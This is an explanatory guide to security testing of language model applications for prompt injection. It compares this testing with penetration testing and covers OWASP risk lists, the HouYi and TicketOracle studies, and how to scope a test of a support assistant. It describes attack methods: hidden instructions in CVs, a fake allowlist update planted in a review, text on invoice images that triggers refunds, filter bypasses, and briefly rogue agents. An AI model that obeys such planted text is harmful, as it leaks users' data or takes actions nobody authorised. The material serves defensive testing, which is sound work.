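# Testing large language model applications for prompt injection and judging the testers

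## Language model applications and prompt injection

A large language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly computing which token (a word or a piece of one) is likely to come next and adding it. A *language model application* is software that sends text to a large language model and uses its output, such as a help desk assistant, a tool that scores job applications, or an assistant that reads and answers email. The application includes its prompts, data sources, tools and filters. *Prompt injection* is text from an attacker that makes the model depart from the instructions of the application's developer or user. A sentence in an email can be enough, so the attacker may need no password or programming skill. Organisations therefore pay testers to try such attacks on their applications before attackers do. Instead of a damaging payload, the tester plants an instruction to produce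 a *marker*, a harmless and unique string or action whose appearance proves that the model followed the instruction.

### One request from start to finish

For example, an employee might ask an assistant in the company's email program to summarise the week's messages from suppliers and book a call with anyone still waiting for an answer.

The application places the employee's sentence after instructions the developer wrote in advance, usually called the system prompt, and sends both to the model. The system prompt sets out what the assistant is for, what it must keep confidential and which tools it has. A *tool* is a function the model can call; here one searches the mailbox, another sends email and a third adds calendar entries. *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) describes the simplest way to combine instructions and user input,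 a prewritten prompt with an empty slot for the user's text.

Next, the application may add material of its own. *Retrieval* means fetching passages from a document store, such as the company's purchasing rules in this case, perhaps, and adding them to the model's input. If the assistant has a memory, the application also adds notes from earlier conversations.

The model's first output is a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names the mailbox search and the search terms. Ordinary program code carries out the search and adds the full text of a dozen emails, all from people outside the company, to the model's input. The model runs again on the longer text, calls the calendar, reads the result, and calls the email tool. This application is an *agent*, meaning that the model chooses and carries out actions through tools over several steps. The employee sees a summary after the calendar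 entry has been created and the message has been sent. The email program may turn parts of the summary into links and images.

By the last step, the input contains text from the developer, the employee and anyone who has the employee's address. Agents generally combine trusted developer instructions with task data in a "unified input", according to *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

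### Why the model does not keep instructions and data apart

Older software had a similar weakness that programmers have largely fixed. If a website builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, the visitor can type a fragment of SQL, the language of database commands, and the database will run it. This attack is called SQL injection. Programmers prevent it with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database engine separately, so that the engine never treats the text as a command.

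Language models have no counterpart to this. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an essay by David C, one of its technical directors. David C argues that a model does not distinguish between data and instructions internally and only predicts the next token. Developers can train a model to favour some text over other text, or mark passages as data, but these measures do not build the distinction into the model's underlying mechanism. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries eliminate SQL injection.

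Developers divide the input to current models with role tags, which mark each stretch as system prompt, user message, tool output and so on. Training teaches models to give the system prompt the most weight and to treat tool output as information only. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined whether a model's internal representation of a passage's role matches its tag. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activations which tag surrounded a passage. Because the wording was the same under every tag, the classifier could learn only the tag's effect on the activations. Then they gave the model text that was phrased like a user's message but tagged as tool output. For one model, the phrasing outweighed the tag, and the classifier put the probability of "user"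 at 88% and of "tool", the true label, at 9%. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier measured the least confusion to 70% where it measured the most. The classifier needs access to a model's internals, so applying this explanation to closed commercial models relies on analogy, though a fairly close one.

Many planted instructions still fail. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) recorded success rates for them from 10.7% to 89.7% on one set of industrial document tasks, depending on the model. But Ye and colleagues point out that a refusal can have either of two causes. The model may give the text no authority because it came from a web page, or the text may merely resemble attacks from its training, in which case a new phrasing can get through.

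A tester looking for SQL injection checks whether the flaw exists, but an application built on a language model is always vulnerable to prompt injection to some degree, so it is more useful to test how often an attack works and what it can reach. David C recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component with privileges that someone with fewer privileges can trick into using them. The developer should then assume the worst case, in which the attacker controls the model's tools directly. For the email assistant, that means a stranger can search the mailbox and send messages from it.

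### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

*Direct injection* is prompt injection that the application's user types in. In the best-known early example, from September 2022, Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, when prompted to translate a text, would print a joke phrase instead if the text contained an instruction to do so. The next day the developer Simon Willison, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), proposed the term "prompt injection", by analogy with SQL injection. Within the week a recruitment startup had released a Twitter bot that answered any mention of remote work, and users soon got it to threaten to overthrow the president. Willison first hoped for an interface that would take instructions and data separately, as a parameterised query does, but by April 2023 a note on the same post described this as extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the model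 designs of the time.

In *indirect injection*, an attacker puts instructions in content that the application reads, such as an email, document or web page. David C gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does so. The recruiter, who is the user, has done nothing wrong and sees nothing odd. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept and tried it on real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat, where instructions invisible to a human reader of a web page still affected the model. The paper also described how an injection could copy itself into an assistant's memory and return in later sessions, or spread as a worm through assistants that both read and send email. It showed that such attacks were possible but did not measure how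 often they worked.

A *jailbreak* is an input that makes a model produce content it was trained to refuse. For example, a user might put a request for drug-making instructions inside a fictional scene to get a public chatbot to answer it. A jailbreak doesn't require a third party or a flaw in an application. It gets past the model maker's training, whereas the recruiter's tool fails because of how its developer joined trusted and untrusted text.

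Sources disagree on whether jailbreaking is a form of prompt injection. Willison's *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* (2024) counts an attack as prompt injection only if trusted and untrusted strings are joined, a test quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* notes that two widely used catalogues, MITRE ATLAS and the 2025 list of the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), file jailbreaking under prompt injection. The broad usage has some logic, since both attacks work through crafted text, but it can hide from a buyer what was tested. A supplier can run several hundred jailbreaks against a chat window and report the outcome as "prompt injection testing" without ever placing an instruction in a document that the application reads.

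### An early count: the HouYi study

The June 2023 study by Liu and colleagues is still often cited for how widespread prompt injection is, but it is best read as history. The researchers first tried the injection techniques then in circulation on ten commercial applications and had only partial success, on two of them. Some applications treated the user's text as material to analyze rather than a question to answer. Others required a fixed format, or worked through several steps and timed out before producing a result.

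The researchers then built HouYi, a tool that infers what an application does from its responses, writes an injection tailored to it, and revises the injection after each failure. They tested it on 36 applications with five goals: revealing the developer's prompt, writing unrelated code, adding a fixed string to an answer, writing spam, and asking users for personal information. They ran each attempt five times and checked the results by hand. HouYi succeeded against 31 of the 36 applications, and ten vendors confirmed the findings, including the maker of the note-taking product Notion. Of the five applications that resisted, three used specialised models and a fourth heavily reprocessed the model's output before showing it.

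An application counted as "vulnerable" if attacks achieved any of the five goals even once. Every attack was direct, so the attacks mainly harmed the vendor, whose prompt could be copied or who could end up paying for someone else's use of the model. The study did not test whether an outsider could reach another user's data, and its figures describe the products and models of 2023.

The study met two difficulties that testers still face. First, some apparent successes in the pilot proved little because the applications were doing roughly what they were built to do. A chatbot is supposed to be able to name the capital of the United States, and a code assistant that returned the test phrase inside a web page was writing code as intended. Second, when an application printed what looked like its secret prompt, the researchers could not tell from outside whether the text was real or the model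 had made it up, so they had to ask the vendors. The vendor of Writesonic, a writing assistant, confirmed that its leaked prompt was genuine.

### Related flaws and the OWASP lists

A test for prompt injection also covers the flaws that determine how much damage an injection does. Most testers take their names for these flaws from two lists by OWASP, a non-profit foundation. The current list for language model applications is the Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026, which OWASP (2026) dates to 3 August. The table gives its order, taken from SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, beside the 2025 numbers. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) still uses the 2025 numbers.

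| 2026 | Risk | 2025 | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Input changes the model's behaviour against the developer's intent |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | Confidential data reaches someone with no right to it |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | The model has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | A third-party model, dataset or component carries tampering |
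| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Corrupted data alters what the model does |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Unlimited use runs up costs, blocks the service or lets someone clone the model |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | False but credible output sways a decision |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 (as "system prompt leakage") | Users can read prompts, tool descriptions or policies meant to stay hidden |
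| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | The search layer behind retrieval leaks or distorts content |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Other software runs or displays the output without checking it |

Eight of the ten entries moved, so a report that cites an entry by number should also give the year. "LLM05" meant improper output handling in 2025 and now means data and model poisoning.

In the email assistant, excessive agency might be a mailbox permission that allows deletion when the task only requires reading. Improper output handling might be an email program that loads images from any address in the summary, and so contacts whatever server the address names. Retrieval can leak information when several customers share one document store. SC Media notes that an attacker may be able to infer things about other customers' documents even when login controls work. Unbounded consumption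 can occur when a user has no limit on requests and the developer pays for each one. OWASP advises developers to assume that users will discover hidden context and to keep passwords and keys out of it. Extracting a system prompt is therefore a minor finding unless the prompt holds secrets or is the only thing enforcing a rule.

The ranking is based on a vote among practitioners, which OWASP checked for the first time against incident data. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* counts 7,714 incidents in the collection, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. By incident count alone, prompt injection would not have made the list, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer clean exploits reach public databases. That may well be right, but the same data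 cannot confirm it. Prompt injection's first place is better evidence of what practitioners worry about than of what attackers most often do.

Agents have a separate list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026, which OWASP (2025) released in December 2025 and which remains in force. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, name its entries:

- ASI01, agent goal hijack
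- ASI02, tool misuse
- ASI03, identity and privilege abuse
- ASI04, agentic supply chain vulnerabilities
- ASI05, unexpected code execution
- ASI06, memory and context poisoning
- ASI07, insecure communication between agents
- ASI08, cascading failures
- ASI09, exploitation of people's trust in agents
- ASI10, rogue agents

This list has no separate entry for prompt injection but includes it as the cause of several entries, most clearly goal hijack. The example cited for goal hijack is EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made an AI assistant leak data. Rogue agents are different because an agent can act against its owner's wishes with no attacker involved.

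According to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, OWASP separates the two lists by the model's role. The first applies while the model is a component inside an application, and the second applies once the model acts through tools, carries memory between sessions and triggers downstream consequences. The email assistant does enough of this to need both lists.

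## How this testing differs from a conventional penetration test

A penetration test is an authorised, time-limited attempt to break into a system, ending in a report of the weaknesses the testers found. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, a 2008 manual from the US standards agency, divides the work into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) runs a scheme called CHECK for firms that test government systems, and its *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) sets out the method they must follow. A web application test usually has six steps: scoping, mapping, finding, exploiting, reporting and retesting.

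Suppose a company wants its supplier portal tested. The portal is an ordinary website with a login, a search box and a database. The testers and the company first agree on the scope, which covers the systems, the threats, the types of test and the time available. The testers then list every address that accepts a request and note the software behind it. To find weaknesses, they check the software versions against public databases of known flaws and probe each input by hand. They log in as different kinds of user because the site may treat them differently.

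If a quotation mark typed into the search box produces a database error, the testers suspect SQL injection. They carefully exploit it to confirm that it is real and see what else they can reach. Access to one system often reveals others, so they may return to mapping. Their report describes each weakness, its likely impact and a remedy. After the developer rewrites the query, the testers try the search box again, and if the attack no longer works, both consider the weakness fixed.

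A test of a language model application goes through the same six steps, but the work in each of them changes.

### Scoping and mapping

A tester who finds SQL injection in the supplier portal already knows that the database is at risk, but the harm from prompt injection depends on what the model can reach.

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a company assistant that can read and send email and open private company data. Hidden instructions could make it send an attacker the company's finances, plans or customer details. If the assistant could not send email or open that data, the same instructions could do much less, perhaps only spoil a summary or mislead its reader. The scope of the test therefore has to list the model's tools and permissions as well as servers and web addresses.

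Testers also map the system differently. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, a guide from a separate OWASP project, tells testers of agents to list every tool, data source and trust boundary, and every place where outside text comes in. For the email assistant, this list includes message bodies, attachments, the purchasing rules and the notes in its memory. A list of web addresses would miss most of these routes for indirect injection.

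### Finding weaknesses, and the comparison with SQL injection

As with a language model, a tester can't try every possible input to a search box. But a tester who can read the code can still rule out SQL injection there. If the search uses a parameterised query, no text typed into the box can become part of the SQL command.

Prompt injection has no equivalent safeguard to look for, so a tester can only try attacks and see what happens. David C warns against filters that block known attack phrases, since an attacker can reword an attack endlessly. NVISO's *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit* describes a team whose chatbot had one rule, never to reveal its system prompt. The team tested it against known jailbreaks, but two days after launch a user extracted the prompt with a variation that was not in the test suite. NVISO sells security testing and does not name the team, so the story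 is more an illustration of a real difficulty than evidence of it.

Testers therefore have to measure coverage by the routes through which text reaches the model, the tools and the known classes of attack they test, rather than by the share of possible inputs they try. They can cover every route, tool and known class, and state how many attacks of each class they sent through each route. The OWASP AI Exchange advises setting the minimum coverage before the test starts and reporting anything left out as a finding.

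David C fears that prompt injection could cause a wave of breaches like the one SQL injection caused, but with no complete fix to follow. By David C's account, SQL injection is nearly 30 years old and peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. A decade of breaches then led to better defaults, and the flaw is now rare on websites.

The two flaws can also occur together in one application. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes earlier research on chatbots that write their own database queries. A chatbot turned a plain English request for the whole user table into a valid SQL command, and the application ran it. Parameterised queries are little help here because they protect a command that a programmer wrote in advance, whereas the model writes this one. The developer has to restrict what the chatbot's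 database account may read and change.

### Exploiting: the same attack can work once and fail the next time

A language model application usually picks each token partly at random from the likely ones, so an email that makes the assistant forward a message on one run may have no effect on the next. A conventional tester can normally write up a flaw after confirming it once. Here, a single success shows that the attack is possible, but an attack that fails once may still work on another run.

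Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built a practice application, TicketOracle, that shows how uneven test results can be. Its assistant answers questions about concerts and has one tool, which fetches any web address the model supplies. The assistant runs on the same server as an administrative interface that answers only requests from that server, so the assistant can reach the interface but an outsider can't. The attacks tried to make the assistant send requests to it. This is server-side request forgery, an old web flaw.

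In April 2026 the researchers ran each attack ten times on each of seven models. With no restrictions in the system prompt, all four direct attacks worked every time on Llama 3.3 70B, and none worked on GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3 Pro Preview disclosed user records in seven of ten trials and deleted data in all ten, but never probed a port. The ten trials were not independent, because they ran in one continuous conversation and the input for each included everything before it. Results varied between trials, but seven in ten is a poor estimate of how often the disclosure attack would work in a new user's session.

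A tester can make the model's output less random by changing its settings, which helps when repeating an old test after a change. But users don't get those settings, and the OWASP AI Exchange tells testers to use the same configuration as the live application. It also asks them to report how often an attack worked instead of a single pass or fail. Testers need to make more attempts if the buyer cares about attacks that rarely succeed.

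Deciding whether an attack worked can also be hard. *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (2024), a report from the European standards body ETSI, calls this the test oracle problem. Testers of AI systems do not know all the correct outputs in advance, so they have less to compare a result with. A marker solves part of this problem if the tester looks for it in the right place. In one TicketOracle attack, the administrative interface sent back an empty reply, so the researchers checked the server's log to see whether the request had arrived. They counted the other attacks as successful only if the assistant also repeated the result to the user. By that rule, an attack would count as failed if the assistant deleted an account but didn't mention it.

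### Reporting: a finding without a patch

CHECK firms must give a solution for each vulnerability they report. For SQL injection, the solution is a small change to the code. TicketOracle shows why a stricter system prompt, the obvious small change for prompt injection, isn't enough.

The researchers added a list of permitted addresses to the prompt and told the model to refuse all others. This stopped every direct attack on every model. They then planted an instruction in a concert review, worded as an update to the list, and had an innocent user ask about the concert. Against Llama, the indirect attack worked in six of ten trials under the original prompt and in all ten under the stricter one. Against gpt-oss 120B, successes fell from five in ten to none. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers changed the attack as well as the prompt, adding the fake update to get round the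 list. Still, an attacker who suspected that such a list existed could do the same.

A more reliable fix is to take the decision away from the model. Ordinary code could check each address before fetching it, or the model could supply only an event number from which the code builds the address. The attacker might still fool the model, but the application would not fetch the attacker's address.

The remedy for the email assistant might be to give it fewer permissions. David C cites a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The assistant could not then use the mailbox search or the sending tool while reading a stranger's email. That would make it less convenient for the employee, so a manager, not just the developer, may have to make the decision. David C adds that if an organisation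 cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong choice for the task.

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) suggests that reports should distinguish a class of attack from each working example of it. A developer who blocks the exact sentence from the report has dealt with only one example, and the report should make clear that the class remains open.

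### Retesting: a result can expire without a change to the code

NIST points out that any security test gives a snapshot of one moment. Given the cost and risk of penetration tests, its guide suggests that testing an organisation's network once a year may be enough. A language model application can change more often than that, sometimes without any change to the developer's code.

A test result may no longer hold after a change to the model, the prompt or the data. The model is the clearest example. TicketOracle reached all seven models through a gateway that let the researchers switch between them without modifying the application. A company could pass its test with GPT-5.2, move to a cheaper model the following month, and have an application that fails every time. Changing the prompt can have a similar effect. If a developer tells the email assistant to act on delivery changes from suppliers,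 an attacker can phrase an instruction as a delivery change. Connecting another document store also opens an untested route for attacks. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends rerunning the tests regularly, at least before deployment, and updating the attacks as new ones appear.

### What carries over, and why testing prompts alone fails

Much of the application is still ordinary software. Although NVISO has doubts about conventional testing methods, it says they still apply to authentication, rate limits, input validation and output filters. Testers check whether one user can open another's records, whether the interfaces reject requests they shouldn't accept, and whether the servers are up to date. CHECK firms must run web tests with different user roles, and this matters just as much when an assistant acts for those users.

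Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe eight types of long-known web flaw that an attacker can reach through a model. In most of these attacks, the flaw already existed and the model only carries the attacker's text to it. In a documented case involving DeepSeek's chat service, an attacker could get the model to output a script, which the web page then ran in the user's browser, where it could read the user's login token. The page displayed untrusted text as live content, a mistake web testers have looked for since long before language models.

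A supplier who only types prompts into a chat window can miss such flaws. TicketOracle with GPT-5.2 would look sound because every attack failed, but the tool would still fetch any address, and the administrative interface would still accept any request from its own server. Someone who called the tool directly, without going through the model, would find the flaw in minutes. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends this kind of direct test for an agent's tools. The failed attacks are also weak evidence of safety against a persistent attacker, because the researchers did not try to tailor their attacks to the models that resisted.

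For retrieval, it similarly advises testers to query the document store directly with different users' credentials and check which documents come back. If the store returns another customer's documents, it has failed the test, even if the model doesn't use them. Many retrieval faults are in this kind of configuration, and prompts alone won't reveal them.

A conventional test alone has the opposite gap. A scanner working from outside would never reach TicketOracle's administrative interface and might well report nothing. The CHECK standard's minimum for web applications names cross-site scripting and OWASP's older list of web risks, but not prompt injection. CHECK firms must test every threat in the agreed scope, so a buyer who wants prompt injection tested should make sure the scope names it.

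### Is this a new discipline?

Some researchers regard all this as ordinary application security with one new type of input. Singh and colleagues call prompt injection an evolution of older web flaws and compare it with SQL injection and cross-site scripting, in which untrusted input also changes what the application does. The TicketOracle study supports this view, since its attacks ended in a familiar flaw that has a known remedy.

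David C argues that prompt injection's resemblance to SQL injection misleads people, including many with experience in web security. Someone who thinks of them as the same kind of flaw will expect a complete fix and may believe a vendor who offers one. The comparison also doesn't show how to test something that fails only some of the time.

Others therefore argue for a separate discipline. According to OWASP's *AI Red Teaming*, conventional red teams test whether an attacker can get into a system, while AI red teams test whether an attacker can make a system act against its own constraints. The result of an AI test is then a matter of degree rather than a yes or no. *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (2026), a security analysis of the agent OpenClaw, adds that established methods such as fuzzing, which automatically feeds a program malformed input, rely on software behaving predictably.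 Supporters of a separate discipline have proposed separate centres for disclosing AI flaws and separate reward schemes for finding them. They also worry that conventional security habits would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field.

Sinha and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, reply that attackers will use whichever part of a system is weakest, whether or not it counts as AI. They note that security testing has already expanded to cover the internet, cloud services and connected devices. Testers have also had to deal with flaws that nobody can fully fix, such as Spectre, a weakness in the design of modern processors. Some conventional flaws are also unpredictable, such as the race conditions on NIST's list, which an attacker can exploit only during a brief moment in a program's operation. One of the TicketOracle attacks was a port scan carried out through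 the assistant, although according to the OWASP page, AI red teamers do not run port scans.

The argument that this testing is ordinary security work is stronger on where the damage happens, while the argument that it is a new discipline is stronger on how to measure a result and what to do about it. Sinha and colleagues cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on conventional red teaming. None of the conventional papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers described scanning or attacks on the surrounding software. Commercial firms may not work the way the published research suggests, but a buyer should check that a team has expertise in both AI and conventional security testing.

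### Penetration test, red teaming or model safety evaluation

Suppliers use these names loosely, and "AI red teaming" can mean almost any adversarial test. A buyer can tell the three apart by asking what conclusion the work will support. The table uses the email assistant as its example.

| Engagement | What the testers do | What the buyer can conclude | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | Look for as many weaknesses as they can within an agreed scope and time | These weaknesses exist, and this is what an attacker could do with them | Whether others exist that the testers missed or that lay outside the scope |
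| Red teaming | Pursue one goal, such as stealing a supplier contract, by any path in scope | An attacker with these skills and resources could, or in this attempt did not, reach that goal, and staff did or did not notice | How many other paths exist, since the team needs only one |
| Model safety evaluation | Send a model many prompts, usually from a fixed set, and score the answers | This model resists these prompts better or worse than another model does | What an attacker could do through the assistant's tools, data and permissions |

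A model safety evaluation is useful when choosing a model, but buyers can easily mistake it for a test of their application. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) complain that most AI red teaming looks for flaws in individual models and neglects the systems and people around them. CSET examined 23 red-teaming resources and related tools and found that the ready-made ones each have fixed assumptions about the attacker built in. A tool that checks whether injected text can make an assistant email out confidential data is little help in judging whether the same assistant might destroy a company's systems without an attacker.

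CSET compares the choice of test to a bank testing its vault. A team with lockpicks and rope can show whether a burglar could get in, but not whether a smooth talker could persuade an employee to open the door. If the bank worries most about the smooth talker, a vault that stays locked should not reassure it. Under the CHECK standard, a firm that knows a requested test won't help the customer understand their vulnerabilities must explain this and suggest an alternative. If the customer insists, the firm must record the advice and the decision in its report.

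## Setting the scope and preparing the test

In this example, a retailer has hired a firm to test its customer support assistant for prompt injection. Logged-in customers can chat with the assistant on the website. Support staff also use it to work through tickets, the written requests that arrive by web form or email. The assistant reads a ticket and its attachments, searches a knowledge base of help articles, looks up orders and sends email. It can't issue refunds. The retailer and the firm now have to agree on what the firm will try and under what conditions.

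### An inventory of the assistant

Testers start by listing the assistant's parts. For each part, they note who can put text into it and what it gives access to.

| Part | Where its text comes from | What it gives access to |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window | Any logged-in customer | A session with that customer's permissions |
| Tickets | Anyone who has the support address | A session with staff permissions |
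| Attachments | The same people; software extracts text from PDFs and photographs | The same staff session |
| Knowledge base | A few editors, who cannot look up orders | Every session, though some articles are for staff only |
| Order lookup | Customers, through delivery notes; the courier, through status updates | In chat, the customer's own orders; in a staff session, everyone's |
| Email tool | The model | Any address, with the retailer's name on the message |
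| System prompt and filters | The retailer's developers | The rules the assistant is meant to follow |

Order lookup is the easiest row to get wrong because an order record looks like the retailer's own data. The customer typed the delivery note and the courier wrote the status update, so either could contain an instruction.

The last column matters most when one session combines several kinds of access. Kroll's *Uncovering LLM Vulnerabilities* (2026), a security firm's account of its own cases, describes an AI agent on a phone support line that checked callers' identities by asking about their past transactions and could then reset their passwords. Because the agent could both see the answers and reset passwords, an injection could have let a caller take over someone else's account.

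An attacker may need only the tools the developer approved. *Pwning Agentic AI Part II*, by the security vendor TrendAI, reports working attacks on three systems, including an agent that sorted support tickets, and each attack used only the agent's approved tools. The retailer should therefore list order lookup and email even if both work as intended.

### Thirty cells

The inventory gives five paths by which an attacker's text can reach the model: chat, ticket text, attachments, the knowledge base and tool results. The retailer then names the harms it cares about. It could copy the 2026 list from OWASP, but several entries there, such as prompt injection and data poisoning, describe how an attack works more than what it costs the victim. Six harms suit this assistant:

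- **Customer data:** one customer's details reach someone else.
- **Internal information:** staff-only articles, the system prompt or access keys reach an outsider.
- **Unauthorised action:** the assistant uses a tool in a way that neither its user nor the retailer wanted, such as emailing a stranger.
- **False answer:** the assistant misinforms a customer or a member of staff, perhaps about a refund.
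- **Unsafe output:** a reply contains a link, image or script that the ticket screen or an email program then loads.
- **Overuse:** requests run up charges or slow the service down.

Five paths and six harms make 30 cells. The retailer's plan might look like this:

| | Customer data | Internal information | Unauthorised action | False answer | Unsafe output | Overuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
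| Chat | Test | Test | Test | Test | Test | Test |
| Ticket text | Test | Test | Test | Test | Test | Test |
| Attachments | Test | Test | Test | Test | Test | Exclude |
| Knowledge base | Test | Accept | Test | Accept | Test | Test |
| Tool results | Test | Test | Test | Test | Test | Exclude |

The firm will attack every cell marked "test" and report how many attempts it made. If a cell is marked "exclude", nobody will attack it, so the risk stays unknown, and the plan gives the reason. Here, an outside company scans attachments for viruses and hasn't agreed to receive thousands of large files. The test system also replays recorded replies from the courier, so testers can't learn from it how the live link behaves under load.

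"Accept" means the retailer assumes the attack would work and has decided to tolerate the risk. The knowledge base editors can already read the staff-only articles, and any of them could publish a false article without prompt injection. The retailer still tests the other four cells in that row, because a planted article could appear in a staff session and reach orders that the article's author can't open.

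A named manager should sign for each accepted cell. In the phone line case, Kroll judged that the design fitted its client's tolerance for risk, because human agents had used the same security questions for years. That record is weak evidence about callers who inject instructions, though it offers some reassurance about callers who guess at answers. The OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to set aside attacks whose risk the organisation accepts, but to keep them in case its circumstances change. For example, if the retailer later lets the assistant issue refunds, a false answer about a refund could lead to a payment.

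If there isn't enough money to test 26 cells, the place to start is ticket text, in the cells for customer data and unauthorised action, because a stranger can write a ticket and the staff session that reads it can open every order. Some attacks will use more than one path, for example by starting in a ticket and finishing through an order record. The testers can record these under the path where the attacker's text first entered.

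### What the testers see and which system they attack

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a survey of case studies and research, compared red-teaming exercises by whether the evaluators could see the system's internal workings and at what stage of development or use they tested it. For the support assistant, the relevant internal details are the prompts, the code and the logs.

Testers without the code, system prompt or logs work much as an outsider would, so their result gives some idea of how hard the attack is to discover. The retailer also doesn't have to share confidential material. But the testers spend paid days guessing which tools exist, and they may miss one altogether. Testers with the code can see at once that the email tool accepts any address. With the system prompt, they can check whether a "leaked" prompt is real, which the HouYi researchers had to ask vendors to confirm.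 With the logs, they can find an email that the assistant sent but never mentioned.

A real attacker may have months, while the testers have perhaps two weeks. Letting the testers see the code makes up for some of that difference, and for most buyers it is a better use of the money than testing without it. A retailer that also wants to know what an outsider could find can withhold the prompts from one tester for the first few days.

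The testers next choose whether to attack the live assistant or a copy. Attacking the live assistant tests the real configuration, but real customers could read a planted article, and a successful attack could expose their data. On a copy, the testers can carry an attack through to the end. CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* describes how the security vendor Zenity built a replica of a McKinsey customer service agent and connected it to a practice version of Salesforce, a system for customer records. The researchers extracted complete records without touching real customers' data. Because they attacked a replica, the result doesn't establish that McKinsey's own agent would have failed the same way.

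Before the test, the retailer should compare the copy's model version, prompts, tools and permissions with the live system's and write down every difference. A sensible compromise is to do most of the testing on the copy, then repeat a few attacks on the live assistant using markers and test accounts.

Testers can run attacks with the application's filters on or off. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends sending attacks through the application's own interface, so that they meet the same filters as a real attacker's text. This run gives the result that matters most to the retailer, but it can hide how much depends on the filter. Kroll tested an online pharmacy's assistant that had a filter to block injection attempts, and the testers got past it and made the assistant give inaccurate information about drugs. A second run with the filters off shows what happens after such a bypass. If the support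 assistant emails order details to a stranger in that run, the filter was the only protection, and the retailer should restrict the email tool. The report should keep the two sets of results separate.

### The attacker's starting position

CSET defines a threat model as a description of the system, its vulnerabilities and the circumstances in which they might arise, including the people involved. It determines which tests are in scope and what counts as harm. For the support assistant, the most important part is what the attacker already has. That could be just the support address, a customer account, a copy of the system prompt or an editor's stolen password.

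The testers should then stay within that assumption. The OWASP AI Exchange tells them to plant text through the access a real attacker would have, such as a comment on a ticket or an upload to a shared drive. A tester who writes straight into the knowledge base's database skips any review that an editor's work goes through and may therefore report an attack that few people could carry out. The opposite error is to assume that an attack needs special access when it doesn't. One of Kroll's clients had an application that checked photographed invoices, which any customer could upload, and issued refunds. The testers added text to an image and got the application to approve a refund that should have gone to a person for review.

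Some harm involves no attacker. One of CSET's examples is a chatbot that gives false legal advice to ordinary users, who then act on it. The support assistant could likewise invent a returns policy without prompt injection. A test for prompt injection won't measure how often that happens, so the scope should specify who checks for such errors.

### Permission from the retailer and from everyone else

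In the UK, the Computer Misuse Act makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime, and many other countries have similar laws. Testers need more protection than an email from a project manager, so someone with authority over the systems should sign a document that names the systems and accounts, the kinds of attack allowed, the dates and the network addresses the tests will come from.

The retailer can authorise attacks only on what it controls. Other companies may run the model, host the ticket system, deliver the email and supply the courier's updates. One of Kroll's retail clients had an outside developer build its chatbot, which linked to the client's Salesforce records, so the scope of that test involved at least two other companies. The retailer should note who owns each part of its inventory, and either get that owner's permission or exclude the cells that depend on that part.

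Model providers often restrict attempts to bypass their safeguards. Their terms vary and change, so the retailer should read the current version and ask for written permission if it is unclear. It should also run the test on a separate provider account. Thousands of attack prompts can look like abuse, and if the provider suspends an account that the live assistant also uses, customers lose the service.

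Testing tools can send sensitive data to another company, so CSET suggests asking whether a tool does this. The contract should also specify what data the testers may keep.

The retailer must also decide whether to warn the staff who watch its systems for attacks. If it doesn't, the test will show how quickly they respond, which the OWASP AI Exchange would take into account when deciding whether a successful attack is acceptable. But the staff may then lock the testers out on the first morning, so at least one person on that team should know about the test.

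### Data, accounts and limits

Synthetic data lets the testers complete an attack without exposing anyone's personal information. The retailer invents several hundred customers and orders and puts a different marker in each record, so that the testers can trace a leaked fragment to its source. The copy also needs a knowledge base of realistic size. If it holds ten articles and the live one holds 3,000, a search will return the planted article far more easily than it would in production.

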